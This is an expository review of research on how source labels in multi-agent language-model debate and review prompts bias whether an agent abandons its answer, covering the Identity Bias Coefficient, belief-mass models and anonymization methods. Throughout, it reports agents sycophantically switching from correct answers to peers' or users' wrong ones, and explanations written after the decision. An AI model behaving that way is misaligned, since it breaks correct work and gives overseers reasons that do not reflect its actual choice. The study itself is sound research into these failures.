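# Hiding who made a critique from language-model agents, and what it does to biased yielding

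## Critiques, sources and yielding in language-model pipelines

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, reading messages and tool results and writing the next answer or action. Developers often join several agents into a pipeline in which one agent drafts and another checks, or several agents answer the same question and compare their answers. Users also take part, mostly by complaining about finished work. Eventually an agent reads an objection to something it has written and either keeps its answer or changes it.

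An objection reaches the agent as text inside a longer prompt, which usually shows where the text came from. A *source cue* is anything in the prompt that indicates this origin, such as a name, a role like "reviewer", a heading like "your previous opinion", or the conversational turn containing the message. *Yielding* means giving up one's own answer for the one an objection supports, whether or not the objection is right. *Biased yielding* is the part of yielding that changes when only the source cue changes and the text stays the same. For example, an agent may give way to a sentence from a user but hold firm against the identical sentence from another agent.

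### The debate round

Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several model instances answer a question, read each other's answers, revise, and usually vote. The form that later work mostly follows comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It runs like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. A program copies each agent's answer into the prompts of the other agents.
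3. Each agent reads those answers and writes an updated one.
4. The program repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, then takes the most common final answer.

The closing vote is a later convention. In the 2023 experiments, the agents mostly converged on one answer by themselves, though not always the correct one. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that did not see each other's answers. But *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) later compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks and found that voting accounts for most of the gain.

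In a second paper the same three researchers write the round as a formula. For Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, agent *i* produces at round *t* the answer

$$y_{i,t} = \pi_i(x;\, Y_{i,t-1},\, y_{i,t-1}),$$

where *x* is the question, $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the set of its peers' answers from the previous round, $y_{i,t-1}$ is its own previous answer, and $\pi_i$ is the model, which samples its output and so can give different answers to the same prompt. The peers' answers and the agent's own answer enter the formula separately because the prompt presents them separately.

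In their debate prompts, Du and colleagues introduced the peers' answers with lines such as "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents". They gave the agent's own answer no heading, although some of the prompts called it "your solution". The template in *Debate or Vote* has an explicit heading for it, "This was your most recent opinion", which the standard prompt in Choi and colleagues' later paper keeps. An agent in this kind of debate therefore reads two competing answers, one labelled as its own and one as somebody else's.

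### The review hand-off

A review hand-off needs only an author agent and a reviewer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran this minimal setup on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. The author solves a problem, and the reviewer reads the problem and solution without seeing the correct answer. The reviewer then either accepts the solution, which makes it final, or rejects it with a written critique. After a rejection, the author receives its solution and the critique and writes one revision, which becomes the final answer.

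Tanveer sorted every rejection by what the author model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did next. A repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, and damage does the reverse. The model may also return the same answer as before or swap one wrong answer for another (a "miscorrection"). Gemini solved 52 of 100 problems without review, 64 when gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, reviewed its solutions, and 58 when it reviewed its own. The gain from self-review was too small to be statistically significant on this number of problems.

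The self-review run shows why yielding should be measured separately from critique quality. Gemini as reviewer wrongly rejected 18 of the 52 correct solutions. Gemini as author changed its answer in only three of those cases, each time to a wrong one, and kept its original answer in the other 15. Final accuracy alone would make the reviewer look fairly harmless, because the author mostly kept its answers despite the wrong rejections.

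*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pipelines in which an upstream agent sends a draft to a downstream agent. The downstream agent writes the final answer using both the draft and its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database. Neither agent writes a critique as such, but the draft acts as an objection whenever it contradicts the answer the downstream agent would have given alone.

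Hand-off prompts contain source cues, as debate prompts do. In *MARS* (2025), a multi-agent system for reasoning tasks, the author agent reads that its answer "was reviewed and marked as incorrect by the meta-reviewer". The prompt also instructs the agent to revise only if it strongly agrees, and not to always trust the meta-reviewer. The agent therefore sees the reviewer's role, a verdict and a warning about that role, in addition to what the critique says about the problem.

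### One objection under three labels

Suppose an agent has to work out how many posts a straight fence needs if it is 30 metres long and has a post every 3 metres, including one at each end. The agent answers eleven, which is correct. It then reads this:

> Thirty divided by three is ten, so the fence needs ten posts, not eleven.

A critique could come from a peer agent, a user, or the model's own earlier output, such as a self-review it wrote one step before. A program can present the same words as coming from any of the three.

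| Apparent source | What surrounds the sentence in the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Peer agent | A heading: "Opinion of another agent" |
| User | No heading; the sentence is the user's next message |
| The model itself | A heading: "Your own review of this answer, from the previous step" |

The objection is wrong in every row because it leaves out the post at the starting end. The user's row has no words that identify a source, so the only cue is the turn itself, which is easy to overlook when stripping sources from a prompt.

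### Three reasons for changing an answer

An agent that switches from eleven to ten may be responding to the argument. The division itself is correct, so a careless reader could accept the wrong conclusion. An agent that does so has yielded mistakenly, but the yielding is not biased if it would have made the same mistake whatever heading the critique appeared under.

An agent that yields to a named critic may be responding to evidence about the critic's reliability rather than showing bias. If the agent is told in the prompt that this critic was right on 97 of the last 100 questions of this kind, some deference is reasonable even before the agent has checked the arithmetic. A drawback of hiding the source is that it can remove this information.

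Alternatively, the agent may be responding to the label itself, which is the only case that counts as biased yielding. In this case, it switches because the sentence came in a user's turn, and would have kept its answer if a peer with the same record had sent the same sentence.

Whether a label is also evidence about reliability is clearer in some settings than in others. In a debate among copies of one model, "your opinion" and "another agent's opinion" come from the same model answering the same question, so the labels give no information about which answer is more likely to be right. A user's complaint is harder to classify. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) considers a user who responds to finished work with "No, that's wrong. Redo it." The user may have found a real bug, changed the requirements, or misread a correct result. The user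 knows better than the agent what the user wants, so the label deserves some extra weight on that question, but not on a factual one such as the number of fence posts.

All three reasons have a measurable effect on at least one current small model. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave a model prompts in which it had given one answer and a peer another, and measured how changing one element of the prompt shifted the odds of the peer's answer against the model's own. On Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, adding the peers' reasoning with the final answers removed multiplied those odds by about 3.7, compared with a prompt that had no peer messages. Adding only the answers multiplied them by about 1.8. In a separate set of prompts, describing the peer's track record as strong instead of poor multiplied the odds by about 1.75. Swapping the "own" and "peer" labels on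 two answers, without changing their text, shifted the odds by a factor of about 2.1 towards whichever answer was now labelled "own". (These factors are converted from the reported shifts in log-odds.) The prompts differed between experiments, so I would not rank the three reasons by these figures, but the results do rule out the idea that an agent in a debate weighs only arguments.

### What a changed answer leaves open

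An agent that changes its answer from eleven to ten after an objection may have done so for any of the three reasons, or for none of them. Models sample their answers, so an agent that was nearly undecided may answer differently when asked again. Batra and colleagues therefore pair every debate with a "reflection" condition, in which agents get the same questions and number of rounds but never see a peer's response, and they find that agents change their answers there too.

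Gong and colleagues tested other explanations for a changed answer: the message might anchor the agent because it comes first, the agent might defer to a teammate label, any second attempt might change the answer, or a change of format might confuse the automatic scoring. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, GPT-4o-mini went from a correct answer to a wrong one 17 times when it saw the upstream message, and twice when it had the same number of attempts without the message. So a second attempt explains little of the harm. On two question-answering benchmarks, they then kept the message but changed its label to "unverified tool output" or removed the attribution. The rate at which agents abandoned correct answers did not detectably change, although one benchmark had too few cases to be conclusive. These results show harmful yielding with no sign of biased yielding, a distinction that could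 not be seen in the log of any single case.

The agent's written explanation does little to show why it changed its answer. Choi and colleagues print a debate in which a Llama-3.1-8B agent considers an infant with persistent diarrhoea and correctly picks temporary lactase deficiency. After reading a peer's response, it repeats its reasoning and conclusion, then switches to the peer's answer, fructose intolerance, "considering the agents' opinions". The peer's argument was mostly about lactose and gave little support for fructose intolerance. When the prompt presented the same two opinions without attribution, the agent kept the correct answer. The difference looks like deference to a label, but this is only one pair of transcripts from a model with random sampling, and a rerun could come out differently.

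Some evidence also suggests that the explanation often comes after the decision. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen3.5-9B responses in which the answer later changed, the forced answer already matched the eventual one 65.4% of the time in debate, against 22.3% in the reflection condition. The gap was narrower on Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% against 35.4%). Reasons written after an agent has settled on an answer may describe the choice without having produced it.

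Comparing different critics does not isolate the effect of the label either. In Tanveer's experiment, the author model left its answer unchanged after 41% of rejections from the same model and 14% of rejections from a different one. This gap may not reflect a preference about sources, because the critiques also differed. Both reviewers read the same 100 solutions, but one rejected 59 and the other 28, and each wrote its own critiques, so one set may simply have been more convincing. To detect biased yielding, an experimenter has to keep the text fixed, change only the source cue, and repeat the comparison over enough questions for the sampling noise to average out. The formal measures of identity bias, and the anonymized prompts used with them, are based on that comparison.

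### Sycophancy and self-bias

Biased yielding can mean deferring too much or too little. *Sycophancy* is deferring to another party more than the content of its message warrants. The term comes from work on chat assistants that agree with their users rather than answer accurately, and Choi and colleagues extend it to agents that defer to peers. *Self-bias* is the opposite error of giving text extra weight because it is labelled as one's own. Choi and colleagues treat the two as extremes of a single tendency, *identity bias*, which is any difference in weight caused by the labels "self" and "peer".

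Du and colleagues noticed in 2023 that their agents were "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Bui distinguishes *false reversals*, in which mistaken criticism leads an agent to break correct work, from *missed corrections*, in which an agent leaves a defect in place despite valid criticism. Bui found, however, that telling an agent to stand firm reduced false reversals only by making it reject valid hints as well. Such an instruction lowers yielding in general and doesn't specifically target the part that depends on the source.

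Sycophancy and self-bias are possible causes of false reversals and missed corrections, but the causes and outcomes do not correspond one to one. A sycophantic agent will make false reversals, but it will also accept good corrections, for a bad reason. Self-bias usually protects the agent's current answer, but it makes the agent more likely to yield when the objection appears under the agent's own name, as in the last row of the fence table.

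## Identity bias and how it is measured

*Measuring and Mitigating Identity Bias in Multi-Agent Debate via Anonymization* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) expresses the comparison of labelled and unlabelled prompts as a number. The October 2025 preprint was published in July 2026 as *When Identity Skews Debate* at the ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. The paper starts with the simplest debate, in which all agents are copies of one model and each agent reads two answers from the previous round, its own and one peer's.

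### Conformity and Obstinacy

Both measures count only the cases in which the agent and its peer disagreed. *Conformity* is the share of those cases in which the agent next gives the peer's answer. *Obstinacy* is the share in which it repeats its own. Writing *own* and *peer* for the two previous answers and *new* for the agent's next one,

$$\text{Conformity} = P(\text{new} = \text{peer} \mid \text{own} \neq \text{peer}),$$

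$$\text{Obstinacy} = P(\text{new} = \text{own} \mid \text{own} \neq \text{peer}).$$

To estimate them, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on each question and pooled the disagreements from all questions and agents. Questions on which the agents disagree more often therefore carry more weight in the estimates.

The two shares may not add up to one, because the agent can switch to a third answer. On 198 questions from GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions, Qwen-7B had a Conformity of 0.647 and an Obstinacy of 0.255, so about 10% of disagreements ended in an answer that neither side had given. Conformity minus Obstinacy, written Δ as in the paper, is 0.392.

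The Δ of 0.392 can reflect an agent's confidence in its own answer as well as identity bias. An agent with little confidence would switch to the peer's answer more often than it kept its own, with or without labels, while one with good reasons for confidence would show a low or negative Δ even if it favoured peers. Separating bias from confidence requires some account of what the agent believed before it read anything.

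### The belief model

Choi and colleagues suppose that an agent has some amount of *belief mass* on each possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total mass. When the agent reads an answer, the mass on that answer grows by $w_i$ if it is the agent's own previous answer and by $w_j$ if it is the peer's.

In symbols, there are *K* possible answers, and $\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$ is agent *i*'s mass on answer *k* at round *t*. The agent produces an answer in two steps:

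$$\theta_{i,t} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad y_{i,t} \sim \text{Categorical}(\theta_{i,t}).$$

The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities, so the agent first draws a set of answer probabilities and then draws an answer from them. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of answer *k* is $\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$ divided by the total mass. The total mass sets how firm the belief is. Masses of 3 and 1 give the same 75% and 25% as masses of 30 and 10, but adding 2 to one of the masses changes the probabilities much more in the first case.

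Reading the two answers changes the masses by

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + w_i\,e_i + w_j\,e_j,$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are vectors with a one at the answer given and zeros elsewhere. The model comes from *Debate or Vote*, in which every answer an agent reads, including its own, adds exactly one. The later paper's change is to let the two weights differ.

The formulas for Conformity and Obstinacy follow in a few lines. Write $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{peer}}$ for the masses on the two disputed answers before the update, and *S* for the total mass after it. Because the answers differ, $w_i$ goes only to the agent's own answer and $w_j$ only to the peer's. Dividing each new mass by the total gives

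$$\text{Conformity} = \frac{a_{\text{peer}} + w_j}{S}, \qquad \text{Obstinacy} = \frac{a_{\text{own}} + w_i}{S},$$

and subtracting gives the paper's Theorem 1:

$$\Delta = \frac{(a_{\text{peer}} - a_{\text{own}}) + (w_j - w_i)}{S}.$$

The bracket with the two masses is the *belief term*, which measures how much the agent already favoured the peer's answer over its own. The bracket with the two weights is the *identity term*, which is zero when the agent gives both sources the same weight.

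### The Identity Bias Coefficient

An experimenter sees only answers, so neither bracket is directly observable. The way around this is to run the debate twice, once with the standard labels and once with both answers presented as unattributed opinions. If the agent can't tell which answer is its own, it has no basis for weighting them differently, and the identity term should vanish from the second run. Subtracting the second Δ from the first should then remove the belief term. The *Identity Bias Coefficient* (IBC) is the result:

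$$\text{IBC} = \Delta_{\text{labelled}} - \Delta_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{w_j - w_i}{S}.$$

A positive value means that the peer label attracts extra weight (sycophancy), and a negative value means that the "own" label does (self-bias).

The first equality is true by definition, regardless of what happens inside the model. The second depends on three premises: hiding the labels makes the weights equal, leaves the prior beliefs unchanged, and keeps the total weight the same.

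Suppose an agent has mass 3 on its own answer and mass 1 on its peer's, and there are no other answers. When it sees the labels, it gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 3.

| Condition | Own weight | Peer weight | Conformity | Obstinacy | Δ | IBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels shown | 1 | 3 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0 | |
| Labels hidden, same total weight | 2 | 2 | 3/8 | 5/8 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
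| Labels hidden, smaller total weight | 1 | 1 | 2/6 | 4/6 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

With labels shown, the agent gives its peer three times the weight it gives itself, but this cancels its greater confidence in its own answer, so Δ is zero. An experimenter who looked only at Δ would wrongly conclude that the agent was even-handed. Hiding the labels reveals the bias, because with both weights at 2, Δ falls to −0.25 and the IBC is 0.25, which matches the identity term, (3 − 1)/8.

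In the last row, the IBC is a third larger even though the labelled agent is the same as before. Hiding the labels reduces the total weight from 4 to 2, so the agent's prior beliefs make up more of the final mass and the subtraction no longer fully removes them. Part of the 0.33 therefore reflects a change in how much the agent is influenced by anyone.

The IBC also depends on the agent's prior beliefs. If hiding the labels also moved the agent's masses from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, the second row would have a Δ of zero, and the IBC would be zero even though the weights in the labelled run are unequal.

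Even when all the premises hold, the IBC measures an effect on answers, not the ratio of the weights. An agent with masses of 30 and 10 and the same labelled weights of 1 and 3 would have an IBC of 2/44, or about 0.05. A low IBC can therefore come from firm beliefs as well as from even-handed weighting, which matters when comparing models or benchmarks.

### Why identical agents should average zero

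For copies of one model, the belief term should cancel out over many disagreements. Suppose two copies both have mass 3 on answer A and mass 1 on answer B. When they disagree, each copy is equally likely to be the one that answered A.

The copy that gave A is the agent in the table. For the copy that gave B, the peer's answer is the one with mass 3. With labels shown, this copy has a Conformity of 6/8 and an Obstinacy of 2/8, so its Δ is 0.5. The average Δ over the two copies is 0.25, which equals the identity term. With labels hidden, the two copies have Δ values of −0.25 and +0.25 when both weights are 2, and −0.33 and +0.33 when both weights are 1. Both pairs average to zero.

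So the averaged IBC is 0.25 in both hidden-label versions. The change in total weight that distorted the single case does not affect the average when the agents are identical and both sides of each disagreement are included.

The zero average does not depend on the belief model. If the unlabelled prompt shows the two texts in random order, and both came from the same model, nothing in the prompt distinguishes the agent's own text from its peer's, and only the experimenter's log records which is which. The agent should therefore end up with its own answer as often as its peer's, however it chooses between them.

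By the argument above, the hidden-label Δ should be zero, so it is a useful check on an experiment. For Llama-8B on the professional-medicine questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, it was −0.157. This must come from either sampling noise or some departure from the set-up the argument assumes. The labelled Δ was only 0.151, so about half of that model's reported IBC of 0.307 comes from the hidden-label run.

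The cancellation fails if the agents differ. A weak model paired with a strong one may have good reason to favour the strong one's answers, labelled or not, so the hidden-label Δ need not average zero. Subtracting it can then change the result, and the total-weight premise matters again.

### Testing the premises

Once the labels are removed, copies of one model can't tell by style who wrote which text, so it is plausible that each agent gives equal weight to its own text and a peer's. Agents built on different models might still recognize their own style.

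A bigger worry is that the two prompts differ in more than labels. The standard prompt always puts the agent's own answer first, while the anonymized prompt shuffles the order. Any preference for the first or last text therefore affects the standard results but averages out in the anonymized ones, so the IBC includes it. Such a preference appeared in a related task in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), where agents scored each other's answers. The agent in the first slot received a mean peer score 0.39 points higher under a fixed order than under shuffled, blind judging. If debating agents also favour the first text, the standard prompt boosts the agent's own answer and the IBC understates sycophancy, but if they favour the last text, the IBC overstates it. Swapping the labels while keeping the texts in the same order avoids this problem.

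If every round is a fresh call to the model, the agent keeps nothing from the previous round except the text in its prompt. The prior mass is then best understood as the model's inclination when it sees only the question, and a heading later in the prompt has no obvious way to change that.

The heading could still affect how the model reads the text. "This was your most recent opinion" might lead it to reconstruct its old reasoning in more detail than it would for an unattributed text, and so to believe the old answer more. In the formula, this would be a change in belief, but the IBC would count it as a difference in weight. The IBC would still be valid as a measure of behaviour, because any change in yielding caused by the heading is biased yielding.

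*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model given advice on a question it had already answered changed its mind 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The experiment hid the answer itself, whereas response anonymization hides only whose answer it is. In the belief model, removing the answer sets $w_i$ to zero, which should make changes of mind more frequent. The result is consistent with a positive weight on the agent's own answer, but it doesn't show whether relabelling that answer changes the prior.

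The premise that the total weight stays constant can be checked against the published figures. In the model, the share of third answers is the mass on all other options divided by the total weight, *S*. If hiding the labels changes neither the beliefs nor *S*, that share should stay the same. It equals one minus Conformity minus Obstinacy.

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks. Removing the labels changed the share of third answers by less than three percentage points in 18 of the 20 combinations. For Llama-8B on GPQA, the share went from 25.0% to 24.8%. In many of the other cases the test has little power, because third answers were so rare that their share would have stayed near zero however the weights changed.

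Both exceptions are from Llama-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its share of third answers fell from 39.7% to 27.7%. This would imply that *S* was about 40% larger with the labels hidden, though averages over many questions give only a rough figure. Constant total weight looks like a fair approximation for most of these models, but it clearly fails in at least one case.

### How closely the model fits

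Choi and colleagues also fitted the belief model to their debate data and compared the fitted Conformity and Obstinacy with the observed values in three cases.

| Model and benchmark | Δ with labels, observed | Fitted | Δ without labels, observed | Fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B, GPQA | 0.392 | 0.483 | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| Qwen-7B, MMLU medicine | 0.435 | 0.452 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Llama-8B, MMLU medicine | 0.151 | 0.171 | −0.157 | −0.174 |

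They describe the match as close, which is true for the medicine questions. The labelled GPQA value, however, is off by 0.09, mostly because the fitted Conformity (0.719) is higher than the observed Conformity (0.647). The fitted IBC for that case would be 0.40, compared with 0.33 observed.

The table is weaker evidence for the model than it may look, because the parameters were fitted to the same debates they reproduce. Predicting results for a new benchmark or a new set of labels would be a harder test. The model also underestimates how often agents give a third answer in five of the six runs. With labels shown, Llama-8B gave third answers in 6.5% of disagreements on the medicine questions, compared with a fitted 1.1%.

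In the last row, the fitted value without labels is −0.174, although identical agents with equal weights should average zero. The fitted parameters must have included either unequal weights or beliefs that don't balance out. Since the model is flexible enough to match a value that its own theory rules out, the match does little to confirm the theory.

### No term for argument quality

The update rule accounts for a message's answer and the weight of its source, but not its reasoning. In the fence problem, a peer adds the same $w_j$ to the mass on ten whether it writes "ten" without explanation or supports it with a page of convincing but mistaken arithmetic. Yet in Batra and colleagues' experiment, a peer's reasoning alone had a large effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

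Choi and colleagues acknowledge the gap and name response quality and context length as factors that a fuller weighting scheme could include, but the gap still affects how to interpret their result. They write that any asymmetry remaining after anonymization reflects an evaluation of content. After anonymization, however, their formula contains only the agent's belief before reading the answers and an equal increment for each source. An agent that ignored the arguments and only counted the final answer letters would also fit the equation. An IBC that falls to zero when labels are removed therefore shows that the labels mattered, but not whether the agent then weighed the arguments.

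When the agents are copies of one model, the omission causes little error in the IBC, because own and peer arguments are equally good on average. When the models differ, better arguments from one side would raise Δ in both runs. The subtraction would remove most of that effect, as long as the labels did not change how carefully the agent read.

Two other papers point to the same limitation. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which builds on the earlier version of the model, notes that the model reduces belief updates to counting and ignores both the position of a message and any self-reflection by the agent. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique" term, through which the agent shifts some belief after reading the debate, according to its own assessment of what it read. If that assessment gives more weight to the correct answer than the agent's previous belief did,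 debate improves the agent on average. In the model without such a term, debate leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged, whether or not labels are hidden.

### Several peers

With more than one peer, some may agree with the agent and others disagree, possibly with each other as well. Choi and colleagues redefine Conformity as the chance that the agent adopts the answer of *any* disagreeing peer. Obstinacy is still the chance that it repeats its own. Writing $W_D$ for the combined weight of the disagreeing peers and $W_A$ for that of the agreeing ones, the difference becomes

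$$\Delta = \frac{\left(\sum_{k} a_k - a_{\text{own}}\right) + \left(W_D - w_i - W_A\right)}{S},$$

where the sum runs over the distinct answers of the disagreeing peers. If every peer has the same weight *w*, and $n_D$ peers disagree while $n_A$ agree, the second bracket is

$$(n_D - n_A)\,w - w_i.$$

With one disagreeing peer, this is $w - w_i$, as before. Each additional peer that disagrees adds $w$, and each that agrees subtracts $w$, so the term grows with the majority against the agent. Choi and colleagues connect it with *bandwagon bias*, the tendency to follow an answer because many others gave it.

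They call this bracket the identity-driven bias, but it can be positive even for an agent that ignores identity. If every source, including the agent's own answer, has a weight of 1, and three peers disagree with the agent while one agrees, the bracket is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. This value comes from the majority alone and would be the same without labels. The hidden-label Δ therefore need not be zero in a group, even when the agents are identical. The labelled Δ on its own cannot separate majority pressure from a preference for peers, so the baseline run is essential here.

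Group size also changes the IBC through the denominator. The agent from the worked example has masses of 3 and 1 and labelled weights of 1 for itself and 3 for each peer. If four peers all give the other answer, the labelled Δ is 9/17. If hiding the labels spreads the same total weight evenly over the five answers, the hidden Δ is 5.8/17, and the IBC is 0.19, down from 0.25 with one peer. The IBC falls even though the agent's preference for peers hasn't changed, because the additional messages dilute the effect of that preference.

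On every benchmark, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen-7B had a lower IBC with four disagreeing peers than with one. They conclude that the bias depends on context, including group size and answer quality. That may be right, but the example shows that the formula can produce a similar drop even when the weights stay fixed.

### Scores instead of answers

Conformity and Obstinacy need answers that either match or don't. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, adapted the IBC to TRUST, a pipeline in which three agents score political statements from −2 to +2 on argument, respect and emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each agent reads the other two agents' scores, reasoning and model names, and may revise. The measure for each score is

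$$\text{signal} = (\text{new score} - \text{old score}) \times \text{sign}(\text{peers' mean} - \text{old score}).$$

An agent that moves from −1 to 0 when its peers average +1 has a signal of +1, and one that moves to −2 has a signal of −1. Dietrich calls the average signal the IBC. Peers' reasoning can justify a move towards them whether model names are visible or hidden, so the counterpart of Choi and colleagues' IBC is the difference between Dietrich's average with names visible and with names hidden.

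Dietrich's experiment bears directly on the equal-weights premise. It tested single-model trios of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2, and a mixed trio with one of each. Hiding names only in the agents' messages to each other barely changed the average signal (by between −0.018 and +0.003), but the agents could still see the name of the model that had supplied the fact-checking notes. Hiding that name too reduced movement towards peers in the single-model trios and increased it in the mixed one.

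Dietrich explains the near-zero result by saying that the two sets of names had opposite effects that cancelled out. The result could also mean that the other agents' names had little influence and the fact-checker's name had more. In either case, a hidden-label run is a sound baseline only if the experimenter has removed every relevant source cue, including those attached to messages outside the debate.

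## Ways of hiding or scrambling the source

A prompt can reveal an author in several places, and each method of hiding the source covers only some of them. In the fence example, the *orchestrator*, the program that builds the prompts and passes the messages, could delete the heading "Opinion of another agent", but the objection would still be in a separate turn and in another model's style. The anonymized debate prompt combines two of the six available operations by removing the "your most recent opinion" heading and randomizing the order.

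| Operation | Cue it removes | Cues it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete names and roles | Model names, titles such as "meta-reviewer" | "Own" and "peer" headings, turn, style, remarks inside the text |
| Remove the "your most recent opinion" heading | The statement that one answer is the agent's own | Grouping, position, turn, style |
| Randomize the order | Position | Headings, turn, style |
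| Swap or permute labels | The link between a label and the true author | The label itself, style |
| Move the text to another turn | Authorship implied by the conversation | Headings, names, style |
| Paraphrase | Habits of wording and layout | Headings, turn, the answer and the argument |

### Labels and order

The simplest method is to delete names and roles, but a program that edits only the headings will miss what the agents wrote about themselves. Choi and colleagues gave agents in some debates personas through system prompts such as "You are a doctor", and such an agent may mention its profession in its answer. Critiques also often contain phrases like "your solution" or "as I pointed out before", which show whose work is under discussion. Deleting the word "meta-reviewer" from the MARS prompt would not hide the reviewer's role, because the author would still read that its answer "was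 reviewed and marked as incorrect".

Removing the heading "This was your most recent opinion" hides the source only if the other heading changes too. If the peer's answer still appears under "other agents' opinions", the agent can infer by elimination that the remaining answer is its own.

Randomizing the order probably does little to hide the source from an agent that starts each round with a fresh prompt, because the agent couldn't have learned from a fixed order that its own answer always comes first. A fixed order could reveal the source if earlier rounds stay in the prompt, or if a developer has trained the model on debates with a fixed layout. Otherwise, shuffling mainly averages out any preference for the first or last text.

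A label swap keeps the source cue in the prompt but makes it false. Batra and colleagues swapped the text in the slot labelled as the agent's own opinion with the text in a disagreeing peer's slot. The swap also changes each text's position, so they ran it once with the "own" slot before the peers' answers and once with it after. They averaged over the two positions to measure the effect of the label, and over the two label assignments to measure the effect of position, which was close to zero on all three models they tested.

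Swapping labels is better suited to measurement than to a working pipeline. If an orchestrator assigned labels at random, no source would benefit on average, but each decision could still depend on the label shown. The agent would also have false information about half the time.

### Stated and implied authorship

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models react differently to authorship stated in the prompt than to authorship implied by the structure of the conversation. Each message in a chat is marked as the user's or the assistant's. Anything in an earlier assistant turn looks like the model's own output, even without a heading or name, and rewording it doesn't change that.

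The orchestrator can remove the implied cue only by starting a new conversation and quoting the draft and the critique together in one user message. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) used both arrangements in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* to test whether models can identify their own writing. Their "assistant-tag" format presents each candidate text as an earlier reply by the assistant, while their "user-tag" format puts the candidate texts and the question about them in a single user message.

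Quoting the draft and the critique in a user's message gives both texts the same source cue rather than removing it. A model that defers to users may give the quoted text extra weight. If both texts gain equally, the choice between them shouldn't be affected much.

### The two debate prompts line by line

Choi and colleagues' two prompts differ in more than the label on the agent's own answer.

| Part of the prompt | Standard | Anonymized |
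| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | At the top | At the top |
| Agent's own answer | Next, under "This was your most recent opinion" | In a shared list, as opinion 1 or 2 |
| Heading of the list | "Based on the following other agents' opinions" | "Based on the following opinions from agents" |
| Peer's answer | Last, as "Agent Opinion 1" | In the shared list, as opinion 1 or 2 |
| Closing instruction | "Consider these agents' opinions to provide an updated response" | The same words |

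The anonymized prompt removes the words "your" and "other" and presents the answers in random order instead of a fixed one. It also includes the agent's own answer in the list of opinions, while the standard prompt keeps it separate.

The grouping changes what the closing instruction covers, even though its wording is the same in both prompts. In the standard prompt, "these agents' opinions" most naturally means the peer's opinion alone, so the agent has an instruction to consider the peer's answer but none to reconsider its own. An agent that switches to the peer's answer may be deferring to the peer or just following the instruction. In the anonymized prompt, the instruction covers both answers.

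A drop in Conformity from the standard prompt to the anonymized one could thus come from the label, the grouping, the order or some mixture. The order is the least worrying of these if Batra and colleagues' near-zero position effect carries over to other models. It also can't explain two printed cases, one about an infant with diarrhoea and the other about a woman with a mild chest infection. In both, the agent gave up a correct answer under the standard prompt and kept it under the anonymized one, but the anonymized prompt happened to put the agent's own answer first, as the standard prompt does. The heading, the grouping or random sampling could each account for the different outcomes.

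To isolate the label with a smaller edit, an experimenter could add "your previous answer" in brackets after one of the two numbers in the anonymized prompt, keeping its shared list and random order. The grouping, the order and the scope of the instruction would then be the same in both versions. Batra and colleagues' swap controls for order but not fully for grouping, because anything else that goes with the "own" slot, such as an instruction that mentions only other agents, stays attached to it.

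The anonymized prompt also keeps the word "agents", so in effect it gives both answers the same label rather than none. In the infant case, the agent compares "Agent 1's explanation" with "Agent 2's analysis", although Agent 1's explanation is its own earlier answer. If an agent treats both texts as a peer's, hiding the labels raises the total weight. The agent in the earlier worked example, which gave its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 3, would now give 3 to each. The total would rise from 4 to 6, and its IBC would be 0.20 instead of 0.25. Such distortions average out between identical agents, so this one mainly matters when the models differ.

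### Recognizing a text without a label

Style is a source cue only when the models differ, as when gpt-oss-20b reviews a draft by Gemini.

When researchers ask models directly who wrote a text, the results vary a lot. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, texts of about 100 or 500 words and a list of the ten possible authors. The models named the right one about 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the 500-word texts, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their answers, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. On the simpler question of whether they had written a text themselves, most models scored below the 90% they would have got by always answering "no".

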